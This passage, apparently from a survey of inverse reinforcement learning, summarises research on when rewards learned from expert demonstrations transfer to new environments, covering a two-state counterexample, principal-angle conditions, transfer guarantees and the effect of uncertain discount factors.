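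These rank conditions assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how badly transfer can go without that knowledge in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example has two states (0 and 1), two actions, γ = 0.9, and a true reward of 1 for each step in state 1.

1. In one environment, the actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random.
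2. In another, action 0 taken in state 0 raises the probability of state 0 at the next step by a small number β. All other actions have the same effect as one another, so this expert chooses almost at random.
3. The rank condition holds for every positive β. But when β is small, the opposite reward, −1 for each step in state 1, explains both experts almost perfectly.

Suppose the agent now moves to an environment where action 0 keeps it in state 0, action 1 takes it to state 1, and it can never leave state 1. (The paper's formula for this environment swaps the two states by mistake, but this version reproduces the paper's result.) An agent trained on the opposite reward stays in state 0 with probability 0.96 at each step. Its return, including the entropy bonus and averaged over both start states, is 4.81 below the best policy's return of roughly 16.2.

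A rank condition either holds or fails, so it does not measure how close two environments are to being too similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with the principal angles between the sets of reward changes that leave each expert's policy optimal. If these angles are small, apart from the one due to adding a constant to the reward, some incorrect rewards fit both experts nearly as well as the true one. They prove that a reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition dynamics with a small loss, provided that both experts are close enough to optimal under that reward. A reward learned from one expert transfers only to environments close to the original. Both guarantees assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum occupancy. Experiments in a grid world supported both guarantees.

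Uncertainty about the experts' discount factors causes a similar problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested pairs of assumed discount factors in a toy environment with two experts. For every pair, it found a reward that reproduced both experts' policies, but about 40 per cent of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks.
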